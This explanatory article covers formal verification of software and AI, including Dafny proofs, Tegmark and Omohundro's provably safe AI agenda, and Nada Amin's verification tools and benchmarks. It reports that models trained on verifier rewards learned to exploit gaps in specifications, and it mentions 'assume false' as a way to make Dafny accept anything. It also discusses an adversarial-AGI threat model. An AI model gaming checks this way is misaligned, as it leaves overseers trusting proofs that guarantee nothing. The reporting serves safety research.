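# Nada Amin, Max Tegmark and formal verification as a route to provably safe AI

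## What is machine-checked code, and why might it make AI safe?

Formal verification means proving, by computer-checked logic, that a program meets a stated requirement on every input the requirement covers. Most programmers instead test a program by running it on some inputs and looking for wrong results. Passing tests doesn't rule out bugs, because there are usually far more possible inputs than anyone can try. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites a security flaw in the Bash shell, a basic part of Unix systems, that went unnoticed for 25 years. Formal verification is still rare because proving a program correct can easily take more than ten times as much human work as writing it.

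Language models, the AI systems that generate text and code, may bring that cost down. Nada Amin, a programming-languages researcher at Harvard, builds tools that language models use to write code that a computer can prove correct. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, both physicists and AI researchers, want developers to deploy only AI systems that provably meet human requirements. Tegmark works at MIT and is president of the Future of Life Institute, and Omohundro founded the company Beneficial AI Research.

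### A small program and its proof

LinearSearch is a short program from DafnyBench in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A verifier is a program that checks whether code meets its specification, the requirement as someone has written it in a formal language. LinearSearch goes through a list from the start and looks for the first item that passes some test. Call the list a, its length len and the test P, so that P(a[i]) is true when the item at position i passes. Positions count from 0. In simplified notation the program is:

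```
n := 0
while n ≠ len:
    if P(a[n]): return n
    n := n + 1
return n
```

Its specification consists of three postconditions, which must hold whenever the program finishes.

| Name | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The answer is a position in the list, or the length of the list | 0 ≤ n ≤ len |
| Match | Either the answer is the length, or the item at that position passes the test | n = len ∨ P(a[n]) |
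| Nothing earlier | No item before that position passes the test | ∀i (0 ≤ i < n ⇒ ¬P(a[i])) |

(The signs ∨, ∀, ⇒ and ¬ mean "or", "for all", "implies" and "not".) For any list, the only answer that satisfies all three conditions is the position of the first passing item, or len if no item passes. The specification doesn't prescribe how to search. Many specifications also contain preconditions, which whoever calls the program must guarantee beforehand. LinearSearch needs none because it works on any list.

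The loop is the hard part to verify because the verifier cannot determine in advance how many times it will run, so the proof has to cover every possible number of passes. The programmer helps by adding a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the loop begins and after each pass. An invariant is one kind of annotation, a line that helps the verifier find the proof without changing the program's results. According to Dafny's guide, *Getting Started with Dafny*, the verifier must prove that the invariant holds on entry and that one pass preserves it. After the loop, the verifier can use the invariant and the fact that the loop's condition is now false.

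LinearSearch has two invariants, and they repeat the range condition and the nothing-earlier condition. The proof then goes as follows.

1. At the start n is 0. That is within range, and there are no items before position 0, so none of them passes the test.
2. Suppose both invariants hold and the loop runs again. Then n is not len, so n is less than len and a[n] exists. If a[n] fails the test, no item up to and including position n passes. Adding 1 to n therefore keeps both invariants true.
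3. If a[n] passes the test, the program returns n. The match condition holds because the program has just checked it, and the invariants supply the other two.
4. If the loop runs to its end, n equals len. That satisfies the match condition, and again the invariants supply the rest.

This is mathematical induction, so the proof holds for a list of any length. Dafny also proves that the loop ends, because the distance from n to len shrinks by one on each pass and cannot fall below zero.

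The program would run the same without the invariants, but the verifier would reject it. Dafny's guide shows this with a nearly identical search, which fails verification because the code alone doesn't establish that the loop has already covered the earlier items. So a rejected program may be wrong, or the verifier may only need more information to prove it correct.

### The argument in four premises

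Suppose now that a language model wrote LinearSearch, invariants included. A person who wants to rely on it has to read the three postconditions and run the verifier, and can ignore everything else. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use the word "vericoding" for this way of working, in which a model receives a formal specification and produces both the code and the proof. If it works for list searches, perhaps it could work for much more consequential things that people ask of AI. Four premises carry the argument from one to the other:

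1. People can trust the verifier, whoever or whatever wrote the proof.
2. Language models can find the proofs.
3. The specification matches what people want.
4. People can state the harms that matter as properties of the thing they verify.

Premise 1 draws on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in his 1998 thesis. This is software that comes with a proof that it obeys some safety policy. The receiving computer checks the proof before running the code and, as *BlockCert* (2025) notes, does not need to trust the producer. The checker can be small. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, cite one for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that takes only 300 lines of Python, so a person can read all of it. Dafny requires more trust because it relies on a large automatic solver called Z3. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, is closer to Metamath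 because a small core checks every step of a proof.

Premise 2 can be tested by experiment. Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf models formal specifications and let them retry after error messages. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. The mix of tasks differs between the languages, so the differences in success rate don't reflect the languages alone. The models date from 2025, so the figures are better read as a lower bound than as a current estimate.

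A small change to LinearSearch shows what premise 3 requires. Without the nothing-earlier condition, a program could meet the specification by returning len immediately, without looking at any items. The verifier would correctly accept it. The fault is in the intent gap, the difference between what a specification requires and what people wanted, and only someone who knows what the search is for can notice it.

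Premise 4 hardly applies to LinearSearch, which can fail only by giving a wrong answer. When an AI system gives medical advice or steers a vehicle, any harm it does happens outside the program, and a proof about the program covers that harm only if it also describes the program's surroundings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accordingly describes formal verification as a complete guarantee "given specified assumptions". It adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave.

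### Tegmark and Omohundro's case for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across most tasks. They assume an adversary more intelligent than the people guarding against it, either an AGI with harmful goals or a malicious person using one. Training a model to behave well makes bad behaviour rarer but does not eliminate it, and such an adversary will look for whatever remains. Evaluations can reveal problems but cannot show that none are left.

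They argue that proof is different because a system cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible, no matter how intelligent it is.

Tegmark and Omohundro then argue that only proof is enough, using Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem states that any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms (every situation that fits them) can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, some situation that fits the description of the system violates the property. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that there must be a way to bring the violation about, and that a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find it. The theorem is less useful in practice than this suggests, because it guarantees that a proof exists but not that anyone can find it. Whether the real machine can get into the violating situation also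 depends on how accurate the description is.

Tegmark and Omohundro allow that infrastructure could be safe without anybody having written down a proof, but people would then have to act on beliefs and evidence, both of which a clever adversary can manipulate.

They expect AI to find the proofs, and do not expect people to understand them. A proof is a string of symbols. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, while the time to check one grows in proportion to its length. Finding proofs is therefore a search problem, like chess or Go, where machine learning already does well. Breaking a proof into parts makes the search much easier. With two choices for each symbol, there are 2⁴⁰ candidates for a 40-symbol proof, about a trillion. If a model can split the proof into two halves and prove each separately, it searches 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ candidates, about two million.

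The plan covers much more than software. A *provably compliant system*, in their terms, is any combination of hardware, software and social systems, or any one of these alone, that provably meets a formal specification. A *provable contract* is a rule that secure hardware checks before permitting a physical action, and *provably compliant hardware* is hardware that operates only under such a contract. *Meta-contracts* restrict how people may create or change these contracts, for instance by specifying a voting procedure.

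Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that wants to use AI to design and release a virus. Under their proposal, the design software would output only designs with a proof of safety, and the chips it runs on would run only certified programs. Neither the DNA synthesizer nor the drones meant to spread the virus would operate without a proof. The group would have to get past every one of these safeguards. Tegmark and Omohundro would apply this approach first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. They compare the result to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rules.

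Some of these rules look easy to formalize. A chip could stop working after a fixed date or outside a fixed area, or it could need a steady supply of digital tokens, so that a regulator could shut it down by withholding them. "Safe for humans", as a condition on a DNA sequence, looks harder to formalize and relies heavily on premises 3 and 4. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that parts of the plan do not exist yet, and they list a formal framework for provably compliant hardware among the unsolved problems. The framework would have to limit the error introduced when engineers treat a physical device as if it were a computation.

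### From neural network to ordinary code

Producing proof-carrying code takes four kinds of work: discovering the algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Machine learning already beats people at discovery in many areas. For example, nobody can hand-write a translation program as good as a trained one. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI, and AI to take over the coding and proving. People have managed those two tasks for large systems, such as the verified operating-system kernel seL4, only with enormous effort.

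But a neural network stores what it has learned in its numerical weights, and Tegmark and Omohundro consider the insides of language models far too messy to verify easily. They therefore expect that powerful proof-carrying systems will generally not be neural networks, a view they call controversial. Networks are good at learning, they argue, because a small change in the weights changes the error smoothly, so training can follow the slope toward lower error. A search through ordinary programs has no such slope. Once training is over, the network loses this advantage, and conventional code should be able to run the same algorithm about as efficiently. This is plainly true for addition, but it is still a prediction for translation or conversation.

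They see two ways to get the knowledge out. A language model could write it as code itself, much as people who can catch a ball have also written down the laws of its flight. Or a second AI system could inspect the trained network and rewrite what it finds as code, which would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside.

*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) describes a toy case of such inspection. Tegmark and Ziming Liu trained a recurrent network to add binary numbers. This type of network reads its input step by step and carries a hidden state forward. An automatic tool turned the trained network into Python code. Tegmark and Liu then translated the algorithm into Dafny and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

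Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tested the method, which they call MIPS, on 62 simple tasks with lists of whole numbers. In the addition network, about 10,000 recorded hidden states fall into four tight clusters. These encode two bits, the output digit and the carry, just as in addition on paper. MIPS replaces the clusters with bits, tabulates how the bits change at each step, searches for the simplest formula that reproduces the table and puts the formula into a Python program. It solved 32 of the tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, failed. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 in total. Michaud and colleagues call this a modest first step. They had dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, and they scored the programs by accuracy on examples, so the programs would still have to be proved correct separately.

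*BlockCert* offers a guarantee weaker than proof for transformers, the type of network behind language models. It replaces one block of a transformer with an explicit substitute and attaches a certificate that a small program can check. The certificate records how closely the substitute matches the original on a chosen set of data, so unlike the LinearSearch proof, it does not cover every input.

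By 2025 Tegmark had made extraction central to the programme. In *Provably Safe AI*, a second talk under the same title, Tegmark (2025) proposed that developers use their most powerful networks to learn, have the networks export what they learned as formally verified software, and deploy that software instead of the networks. Tegmark said that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask for the code and verify it rather than put Bengio in the rocket to steer.

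Tegmark conjectures that the fraction of a network's knowledge that can be extracted as code grows with the network's intelligence, so systems close to superintelligence would be very good at turning what they know into verified code. He supports this by comparing cats, which cannot code, with people, who can code a modest fraction of what they know. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two cases, and nobody has measured the fraction in either. Tegmark and Omohundro had worried about the same relationship in 2023, because if a system must reach AGI level before it can explain itself in code, this route to safety becomes available only after someone has built AGI, which may be too late.

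In *Neural network interpretability*, Tegmark (2026) still describes "self-export" of this kind as the ultimate challenge for the field. Even complete success would not help establish premise 3, because verifying a translation program requires a formal statement of what makes a translation good, and extraction does not provide one.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about harm in the world has to connect a program's inputs to real-world outcomes, not just to its outputs as the LinearSearch proof does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a general framework for doing this. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together. One of its examples is a self-driving car.

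| Component | What it must deliver | For a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| World model: a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it | Predictions of what each output would lead to, covering every effect that bears on the specification | Other road users and how they behave, road layout, weather, time of day |
| Safety specification: a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | Society's risk criteria, in terms that the world model can express | Driving rules in order of priority, and a smaller core set for unfamiliar conditions |
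| Verifier | A proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not | For instance, an upper limit on the chance of a collision in the modelled conditions |

The car will probably contain neural networks that recognize pedestrians, and nobody has a formal definition of a correctly recognized pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that engineers can often specify safety for the whole vehicle even when they can't specify it for a part. They also want monitors that check during the drive whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If the assumptions fail, a backup system has to take over, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. They suggest describing the driving conditions in languages such as Scenic, in which engineers write scenarios as programs with probabilities. *ScenicProver*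 (2025) has since extended Scenic so that engineers can combine proofs about some components with tests of others. On two example systems, this gave a stronger result for the same amount of testing, provided certain assumptions hold.

The plan to replace networks with code is one of several options under the framework. The AI system can also remain a black box if the verifier and the world model together establish that its output is acceptable.

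However, the guarantee can be no better than the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how to calculate the effect of the model's errors in a simple case. Suppose a proof covers n steps of a system's operation, and the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, even when the proof contains no mistakes.

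## What has Nada Amin built, and why?

Nada Amin works on ordinary software, where a proof about a program doesn't need a world model. In a proposal on Manifund, a website where people raise money for charitable projects, she writes that she wants to make sure "the code AI pushes to the Internet is safe and bug-free".

Asked in a Manifund application what everyone else is wrong about, Amin answers that most people in verification are training models to write better proofs, often in mathematics rather than programming. Meanwhile, agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks by themselves, publish large amounts of buggy code, much of which becomes training data for further models. Amin thinks the best models can already write the proofs fairly easily with the right tools, so the job now is to get those tools to working engineers.

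In the abstract of a 2026 talk, posted on Meetup, Amin argues that AI makes large-scale verification both possible and necessary: "because of AI, we must do it at scale". Graciolli and Amin argue in *You Don’t Know Jack About Formal Verification* (2026) that AI is removing the cost of writing proofs. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) cites an estimate that poor software quality cost the US economy $2.08 trillion in 2020.

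According to Amin's page at Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), the goal is to build systems that are "correct by construction". Programmers use this phrase for software they make correct while building it, instead of relying on tests afterwards. Amin came to AI from programming languages, after working on compilers at Google and on the team behind the language Scala. The longer-term goal, according to the Kempner Institute's *Nada Amin* profile, is a formal theory of intelligence based on programs that can reason about themselves. Amin treats the exchange between a language model and a verifier as a manageable place to start.

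### VerMCTS: checking programs before they are finished

In 2024, open language models were poor at writing Dafny. *VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024), which Amin co-wrote, addresses this by running the verifier while the model is still writing. Another remedy is to sample many complete programs and keep any that the verifier accepts, but a mistake in the first few lines then wastes everything after it.

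Their method adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs use to choose moves. Each node of the tree is a partial program, and its branches are different ways to continue. The search repeats these steps:

1. It selects the most promising partial program, using a score explained below.
2. The model continues that program line by line until the verifier can give a verdict. In Dafny this usually means waiting for a whole function.
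3. If the verifier rejects the result, the search discards the new lines and records −1 against the partial program they came from.
4. If the verifier accepts the result, the search adds it to the tree and records +1. A complete program that passes ends the search.
5. Otherwise, the search passes the +1 or −1 back to every earlier node on the branch and starts again.

Nothing the model writes later can repair a rejected part of the program, but even after a part is accepted, the rest may turn out to be impossible to prove. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the recorded value therefore never underestimates the continuation it scores. They suspect that this tendency to overestimate helps the search go deep on problems with many steps.

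The score combines a branch's record with a bonus for branches that the search has neglected:

```
score = p · c · √(log N_parent / N) + (v₁ + … + v_N) / N
```

N is the number of visits to the node, N_parent is the number of visits to its parent, and each v is a recorded +1 or −1. The constant c sets the size of the bonus, and p is 1 for ordinary nodes. Suppose c is 3, the value Brandfonbrener and colleagues chose, and the search has visited a parent ten times. Branch A has five passes and one failure, so it scores about 2.5. Branch B has one pass and two failures, so it scores about 2.3. The search picks A, but if that visit fails, A drops to about 2.2 and the search moves to B.

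Every node also has a "widen" child. When the search selects it, the model generates another continuation of the same partial program. This child starts with a value of 0 and has a p of 0.1, so the search tends to go deeper but can still try a new continuation when the existing branches do badly.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested VerMCTS on 15 problems, nine in Dafny and six in the proof assistant Coq. One problem is to write a program that simplifies arithmetic expressions by removing additions of 0, and to prove that this never changes an expression's value. The model has to state the lemma (a supporting statement with its own proof) as well as prove it, so it could pass by proving something easier. To prevent this, the researchers added a second lemma, hidden from the model, that states the required property. Its proof relies on the model's lemma, so the verifier rejects it if the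 model has proved the wrong thing.

They measured success with pass@T, the probability of solving a problem before the model has produced T tokens, or word fragments. This is fairer than counting attempts, because one tree search can use many more tokens than sampling one program. With 5,000 tokens, VerMCTS succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than repeated sampling of complete programs. In Dafny this was a fourfold improvement, while in Coq repeated sampling solved nothing within that limit. A method that showed the model its error messages did worst of the four they compared.

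The gain is large, but the test had only 15 problems, and the team tuned the settings on one of them. Every method failed on one Dafny problem and three Coq problems within 5,000 tokens. The model was also weak by present standards. In the talk abstract, Amin reports that since Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a model can work on a Dafny lemma for thirty minutes and produce a complete proof.

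### Formal Disco: making programs to learn from

Open models have lagged behind partly because they have few examples to learn from. GitHub holds millions of Python projects, while DafnyBench, the largest public collection of Dafny programs before 2026, has fewer than 800 files. In *FORMAL DISCO*, Poesia, Henniger and colleagues (2026), including Amin, therefore had language models write the examples. They released the system that July.

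Three kinds of worker, each a language model with its own instructions, share a list of tasks. An *initiator* receives the README, or introductory file, of a random GitHub project and up to two excerpts from the language's documentation. It writes a small program on a related theme, with a specification and proof. If the verifier rejects the program, a *fixer* uses the errors to try to repair it, up to three times. If the verifier accepts it, an *extender* adds something, such as another function or lemma, and the verifier checks the larger program.

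Dividing the work this way produced much larger programs. When one Claude agent wrote each Dafny program from start to finish, the programs averaged 85 lines and never exceeded 128. With three workers they averaged 268 lines, and the longest had more than 3,000. Without the random READMEs, Claude kept returning to textbook exercises such as stacks and search trees, and the names in its programs drew on 151 distinct words instead of 555.

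Claude models wrote the first batch of examples. Poesia and colleagues used it to train Qwen 2.5-Coder 32B, an open model that is cheaper to run, and then had Qwen generate further batches and learn from its own successes. A model trained on everything that passes the verifier can raise its success rate by writing trivial programs, so they trained Qwen only on the third of successful examples whose programs were rarest.

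To measure rarity, they take some feature f of a program, such as the arrangement of its loops. P(v) is the fraction of programs in the dataset for which the feature has the value v. The *surprisal* S of a program p, and the *entropy* H of the feature across the dataset, are then:

```
S(p) = −log P(f(p))
H(f) = −Σ P(v) · log P(v)
```

The sum runs over all values of the feature, and H is the average surprisal of the programs. For example, a set of 100 programs might have 90 with no loop, nine with a single loop and one with a loop inside another. In base 2, the surprisals are about 0.15, 3.5 and 6.6, and the entropy is about 0.52. If the three types were equally common, the entropy would be 1.58. A million copies of one program have an entropy of 0, so a large dataset can still be useless by this measure.

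Poesia and colleagues use four features: the number of annotations per method (a Dafny procedure), the size of lemmas, the arrangement of loops and the size of methods. They rank every program by surprisal on each feature and keep its best rank, so a program can qualify by being unusual on just one feature.

After five rounds, Qwen matched or beat the original Claude models at all three jobs in both Dafny and Verus. Its programs also became more varied on the chosen features, whereas models that learn from their own output often become repetitive. The selection rule's contribution is harder to judge, because Poesia and colleagues tested removing the division of labour, the READMEs and the documentation, but those tests either left the rule in place or didn't involve it. Human-written programs in DafnyBench still vary more in the form of their annotations, which the rule does not target.

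The project has released more than 100,000 verified programs in Dafny, Verus and Frama-C, a verifier for the language C. To find out whether these programs are useful, Poesia and colleagues trained Qwen on them and tested it on programs from outside the system. In one task, they removed the annotations from a program and the model had to put back enough for the verifier to accept it. In the other, they removed the proof of a lemma.

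| Task | Qwen before training | Qwen after training | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations, 555 DafnyBench programs | 19.5% in 16 attempts | 40.4% in 16 attempts | 41.4% in one attempt |
| Annotations, 149 Verus programs | 8.7% in one attempt | 43.0% in one attempt | 43.0% in one attempt |
| Proofs of 357 DafnyBench lemmas | 4.5% in one attempt | 25.5% in one attempt | 61.6% in one attempt |

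The training clearly helped Qwen, but on DafnyBench it needed 16 attempts to match what Opus achieved in one. Extra attempts take more computing time but don't reduce reliability, because the verifier rejects the failures, so the smaller model may still be a good choice if it is cheap enough to run. Opus was far ahead on lemmas, where Qwen had reached only 39.8% after 32 attempts. Poesia and colleagues had not trained Qwen to reason in writing before it answered, as Opus did, so they regard their results as a lower bound on what training on the data can achieve.

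In the Manifund proposal, written before the release, Amin says that the data makes open models better than Claude Opus in a single attempt. The published results are weaker than that, with open models matching Opus on Verus annotations and doing clearly worse on lemmas.

Formal Disco also fits poorly with the proposal's main argument. It trains models to write proofs, and Amin says in the proposal that such training solves "only a tiny sliver of the problem". She describes Formal Disco as the academic side of her work. Midspiral, the company she founded with Fernanda Graciolli, makes the tools for engineers.

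### From dafny-replay to LemmaScript

In *New open tool*, Fernanda Graciolli describes Midspiral's long-term vision, in which people decide what to build, AI builds it, and machines guarantee that it is correct. The company started with dafny-replay, a testbed for web apps in which Dafny verifies the logic that changes an app's data. Midspiral says a web developer with no expertise in formal verification used it to build a working app.

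Its successor, lemmafit, adds the same method to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent writes the app's logic in Dafny, and a background program runs the verifier whenever the file changes. Once the proof succeeds, lemmafit compiles the Dafny code into JavaScript, which web browsers run, and the agent builds the user interface around it. Few people use it so far. Socket's *lemmafit* page for a version from June 2026 lists 18 downloads a week.

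An attendee at an April 2026 seminar by Amin and Graciolli noted on the blog emptysqua.re that JavaScript compiled from Dafny is bloated and slow. Whole numbers in Dafny have no upper limit, for example, so the compiled program must use a slower type of number everywhere. Compiling from Dafny also suits new projects much better than existing ones. Graciolli writes in a later newsletter that Midspiral wanted the code it proves to be closer to the code that already runs, so Amin built a compiler that works in the opposite direction.

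This became LemmaScript. Programmers, or their agents, write ordinary TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking, and put the specification in special comments. The program runs as before because TypeScript ignores comments. These examples come from Midspiral's *LemmaScript (Tech Preview)*, and they would suit a search much like LinearSearch:

| Comment | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `//@ requires arr.length > 0` | Precondition: the list is not empty |
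| `//@ ensures \result >= -1 && \result < arr.length` | Postcondition: the answer is −1 or a position in the list |
| `//@ invariant 0 <= i && i <= arr.length` | Loop invariant: the position i stays within range |
| `//@ decreases arr.length - i` | This number shrinks on every pass, so the loop ends |

LemmaScript translates the TypeScript code and comments into Dafny or Lean. If the verifier cannot finish the Dafny proof by itself, a language model adds annotations and lemmas to the translated file. The model may only add lines, so it cannot make the proof easier by rewriting the program. The proof is about the translation, but the computer runs the original TypeScript, so the guarantee holds only if the translation is faithful.

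Programmers can also tell the verifier to assume something without proof, and some of Midspiral's case studies do so where LemmaScript cannot yet model a piece of TypeScript. Unverified code elsewhere in the app may call a verified function with inputs that violate its preconditions, so LemmaScript can generate a wrapper that checks them as the program runs. A companion tool, claimcheck, compares the formal specification with a description in plain English.

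Midspiral's booking app, Quota, shows where the proof stops. Providers offer time slots with limited places, and many users may try to book the same slot at once. The central condition in Midspiral's specification is that, for every slot j,

```
confirmedCount(bookings, j) <= slots[j].capacity
```

An empty list of bookings satisfies this, and the proof shows that every booking or cancellation preserves it. User actions replace the loop passes in LinearSearch, so the proof covers any sequence of actions. Midspiral also proves that the app accepts a new booking exactly when there is room, that repeating a request does not book a second place, and that cancelling frees the place. The server makes the final decision on each booking, using the same verified file that runs in the browser.

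Midspiral says the proof does not cover sign-in, the user interface, network connections and storage, email, the slots' dates and times, or protection against abuse. The app could therefore still email a customer the wrong time for a slot, even though the proof guarantees that the slot is not overbooked.

Midspiral has applied the same method to its AI coding agent, henri. A verified gate decides whether to allow each action the model requests. Users can give the agent automatic permission to work in one folder, and the proof shows that this permission never covers files outside that folder.

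Most of the proofs use Dafny alone. In the talk abstract, Amin reports that a problem is almost always easier for models in Dafny than in Lean, where it is sometimes intractable. At the seminar, she and Graciolli suggested that Lean's error messages may lead models to focus on details rather than the overall goal.

Amin also makes the bolder claim in the Manifund proposal that verification guides agents to better programs, sometimes faster. The meeting-poll app Rallly is an example of how it could help. Rallly ranks dates by the score (yes + if need be) × 1000 + yes, which should put the date with the most available people first and use "yes" votes to break ties. While trying to prove that different vote counts always give different scores, Midspiral found that this fails once a date has 1,000 "yes" votes. A date with 1,000 "yes" votes and no others scores the same as one with 1,001 "if need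 be" votes and no "yes" votes. Few polls are that large, but ordinary tests would probably have missed the problem.

Verification can also mislead a developer. In *From Intent to Proof*, an online discussion that nextos started, one of dafny-replay's authors describes using a specification with faulty logic and "proving something useless", which then worked badly in practice.

Midspiral itself chose the projects for the case studies and wrote them up, more than 20 according to the proposal. They show that agents can complete such proofs for real TypeScript, but not how often agents fail or how long the work would have taken without verification. Amin calls the evidence that verification guides development anecdotal, and asks for $10,000 partly to measure success rates, program quality and development speed.

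## How does Amin's work relate to the provably safe AI agenda?

Amin and Tegmark's only joint paper is DafnyBench, which they wrote with eight other researchers in 2024. The reasons it gives for the work, the harm from bugs and the cost of proofs, are close to Amin's own. They and their coauthors hope AI will bring that cost close to zero, so that verification becomes a routine last step in compiling a program. The introduction cites an exploded Ariane rocket and security flaws in widely used software, but does not mention dangers from advanced AI.

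The benchmark contains 782 verified Dafny programs, 556 of them from GitHub and the rest from two smaller collections. The test is the annotation task that Poesia and colleagues later used for Formal Disco. For LinearSearch, this means restoring the two invariants without being told where they were. The model had ten attempts and received Dafny's error message after each failure. It was not allowed to change the preconditions or postconditions, or to write `assume false`, which makes Dafny accept anything because every statement follows from a false one.

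Claude 3 Opus did best, verifying 67.8% of the programs. Dafny can verify 26.9% of them without annotations, so if Opus passed all of these, it solved about 56% of the others. The best models succeeded on about 54% of programs at the first attempt and gained little after the fifth, which suggests that they made poor use of the error messages. They did worse on longer programs and on those that needed more annotations. The programs came with specifications, so the results bear on premise 2 (that language models can find the proofs) but not on whether the specifications match what people want.

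### From DafnyBench to vericoding

Tegmark continued this line of work without Amin in the vericoding benchmark, which has 12,504 formal specifications (7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus). It is harder than DafnyBench because the model has to write the program as well as the proof. Bursuc and colleagues report success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, but they count a task as solved if at least one of nine models solved it, and no single model did nearly as well.

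| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model | Tasks taken from DafnyBench, solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 72% |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 35% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 34% |

The last column covers about 440 tasks that exist in all three languages. On these, models do as well in Lean as in Verus, and still do much better in Dafny. Bursuc and colleagues think models do worse in Lean because most of the Lean they were trained on is mathematics. In Verus, a proof also has to deal with machine details, such as numbers that grow too large for the space reserved for them.

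They also repeated the original DafnyBench test and report that success rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year. The 96% again combines the results of all the models. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%, which is the fairer comparison with Claude 3 Opus's 68%.

Yet the newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 41% in the Formal Disco tests, which also used DafnyBench. Its score was lower because it had only one attempt and Poesia and colleagues had left out easy programs. A success rate for verified code therefore means little unless we know how many attempts the model had and which programs were included.

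Weak specifications can also raise the figures. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had badly translated ones. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis Tegmark supervised, Tan (2026) trained open models by rewarding them for Dafny programs that passed the verifier. The share that passed rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had partly learned to exploit gaps in the specifications. Tan then removed the faulty tasks and trained on the rest, this time letting the model revise its work after error messages. The pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

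### Results from 2026

Results have improved fastest on Verina, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. In mid-2025 the best model produced successful proofs for 3.6% of them with one trial per task, according to figures quoted in *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*. In the vericoding tests later that year, at least one of the nine models solved 25%. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* now lists 100% for the company's own system and 96.8% for Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic. These specialized provers probably search for much longer than a model with one or five attempts, so the rise isn't due to better models alone. Still, Verina is now too easy to show further progress.

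Verifying harder programs has also become manageable. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 published algorithms, most of them about networks. The model first turned the published description into pseudocode and a set of preconditions and postconditions, which a person reviewed. Software then locked these conditions and every definition they depend on, because a weaker definition would weaken a condition without changing its wording. The model also tested its loop invariants on random inputs before trying to prove them, which exposed false ones early.

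The most demanding algorithm checks whether a network would stay connected after the loss of any two points. Its verified version has 9,731 lines and 370 lemmas, and took 14 days from the first specification to the finished proof. Wesselink and colleagues know of no earlier machine-checked proof of the algorithm. Many other algorithms took a day, but a few took months, including long periods when the work stood still. People sometimes had to tell the model to change its approach. The collection contains only finished verifications, so it doesn't show how often attempts succeed.

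Lean FRO (2026), the organization that develops Lean, describes a proof about the programming language Move that took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it.

### Verifying Signal

Most benchmark programs are short. A typical solution in the vericoding benchmark, for example, has fewer than 100 lines. To try verification on software that people depend on, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation began with curve25519-dalek, a Rust cryptography library. The messaging app Signal and the anonymity network Tor use it, according to the foundation's *Formally Verifying*.

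This turned out to be much harder. In *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, Lummis (2026) announced a talk by Theodore Ehrenborg of the foundation on a benchmark made from the library. An expert sometimes needs days to verify a single function, and GPT-5-mini could reproduce 17 of 65 Lean proofs. GPT-5-mini is a small model, but in May Tan, who built a related benchmark from the same library, also called the preliminary results weak.

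In April 2026 Signal, the foundation and Lean FRO announced Signal Shot, a public project to verify both the Signal protocol and its Rust code in Lean. Signal secures the messages of more than 100 million people, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*. Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, set out the stages:

1. One group proves that the protocol, as an abstract exchange of messages, is secure against a defined attacker. Meanwhile, another group translates individual Rust functions into Lean and proves that each does what its specification requires.
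2. The groups connect the two sets of proofs, to show that the functions really carry out the protocol.
3. They extend the proofs to the management of whole sessions and to several protocols working together.

In this plan, people write the specifications and coding agents can write the proofs. Lean checks that the proofs are correct, and people check that they are readable and easy to maintain. In April the project was still asking volunteers to supply specifications and proofs for many functions.

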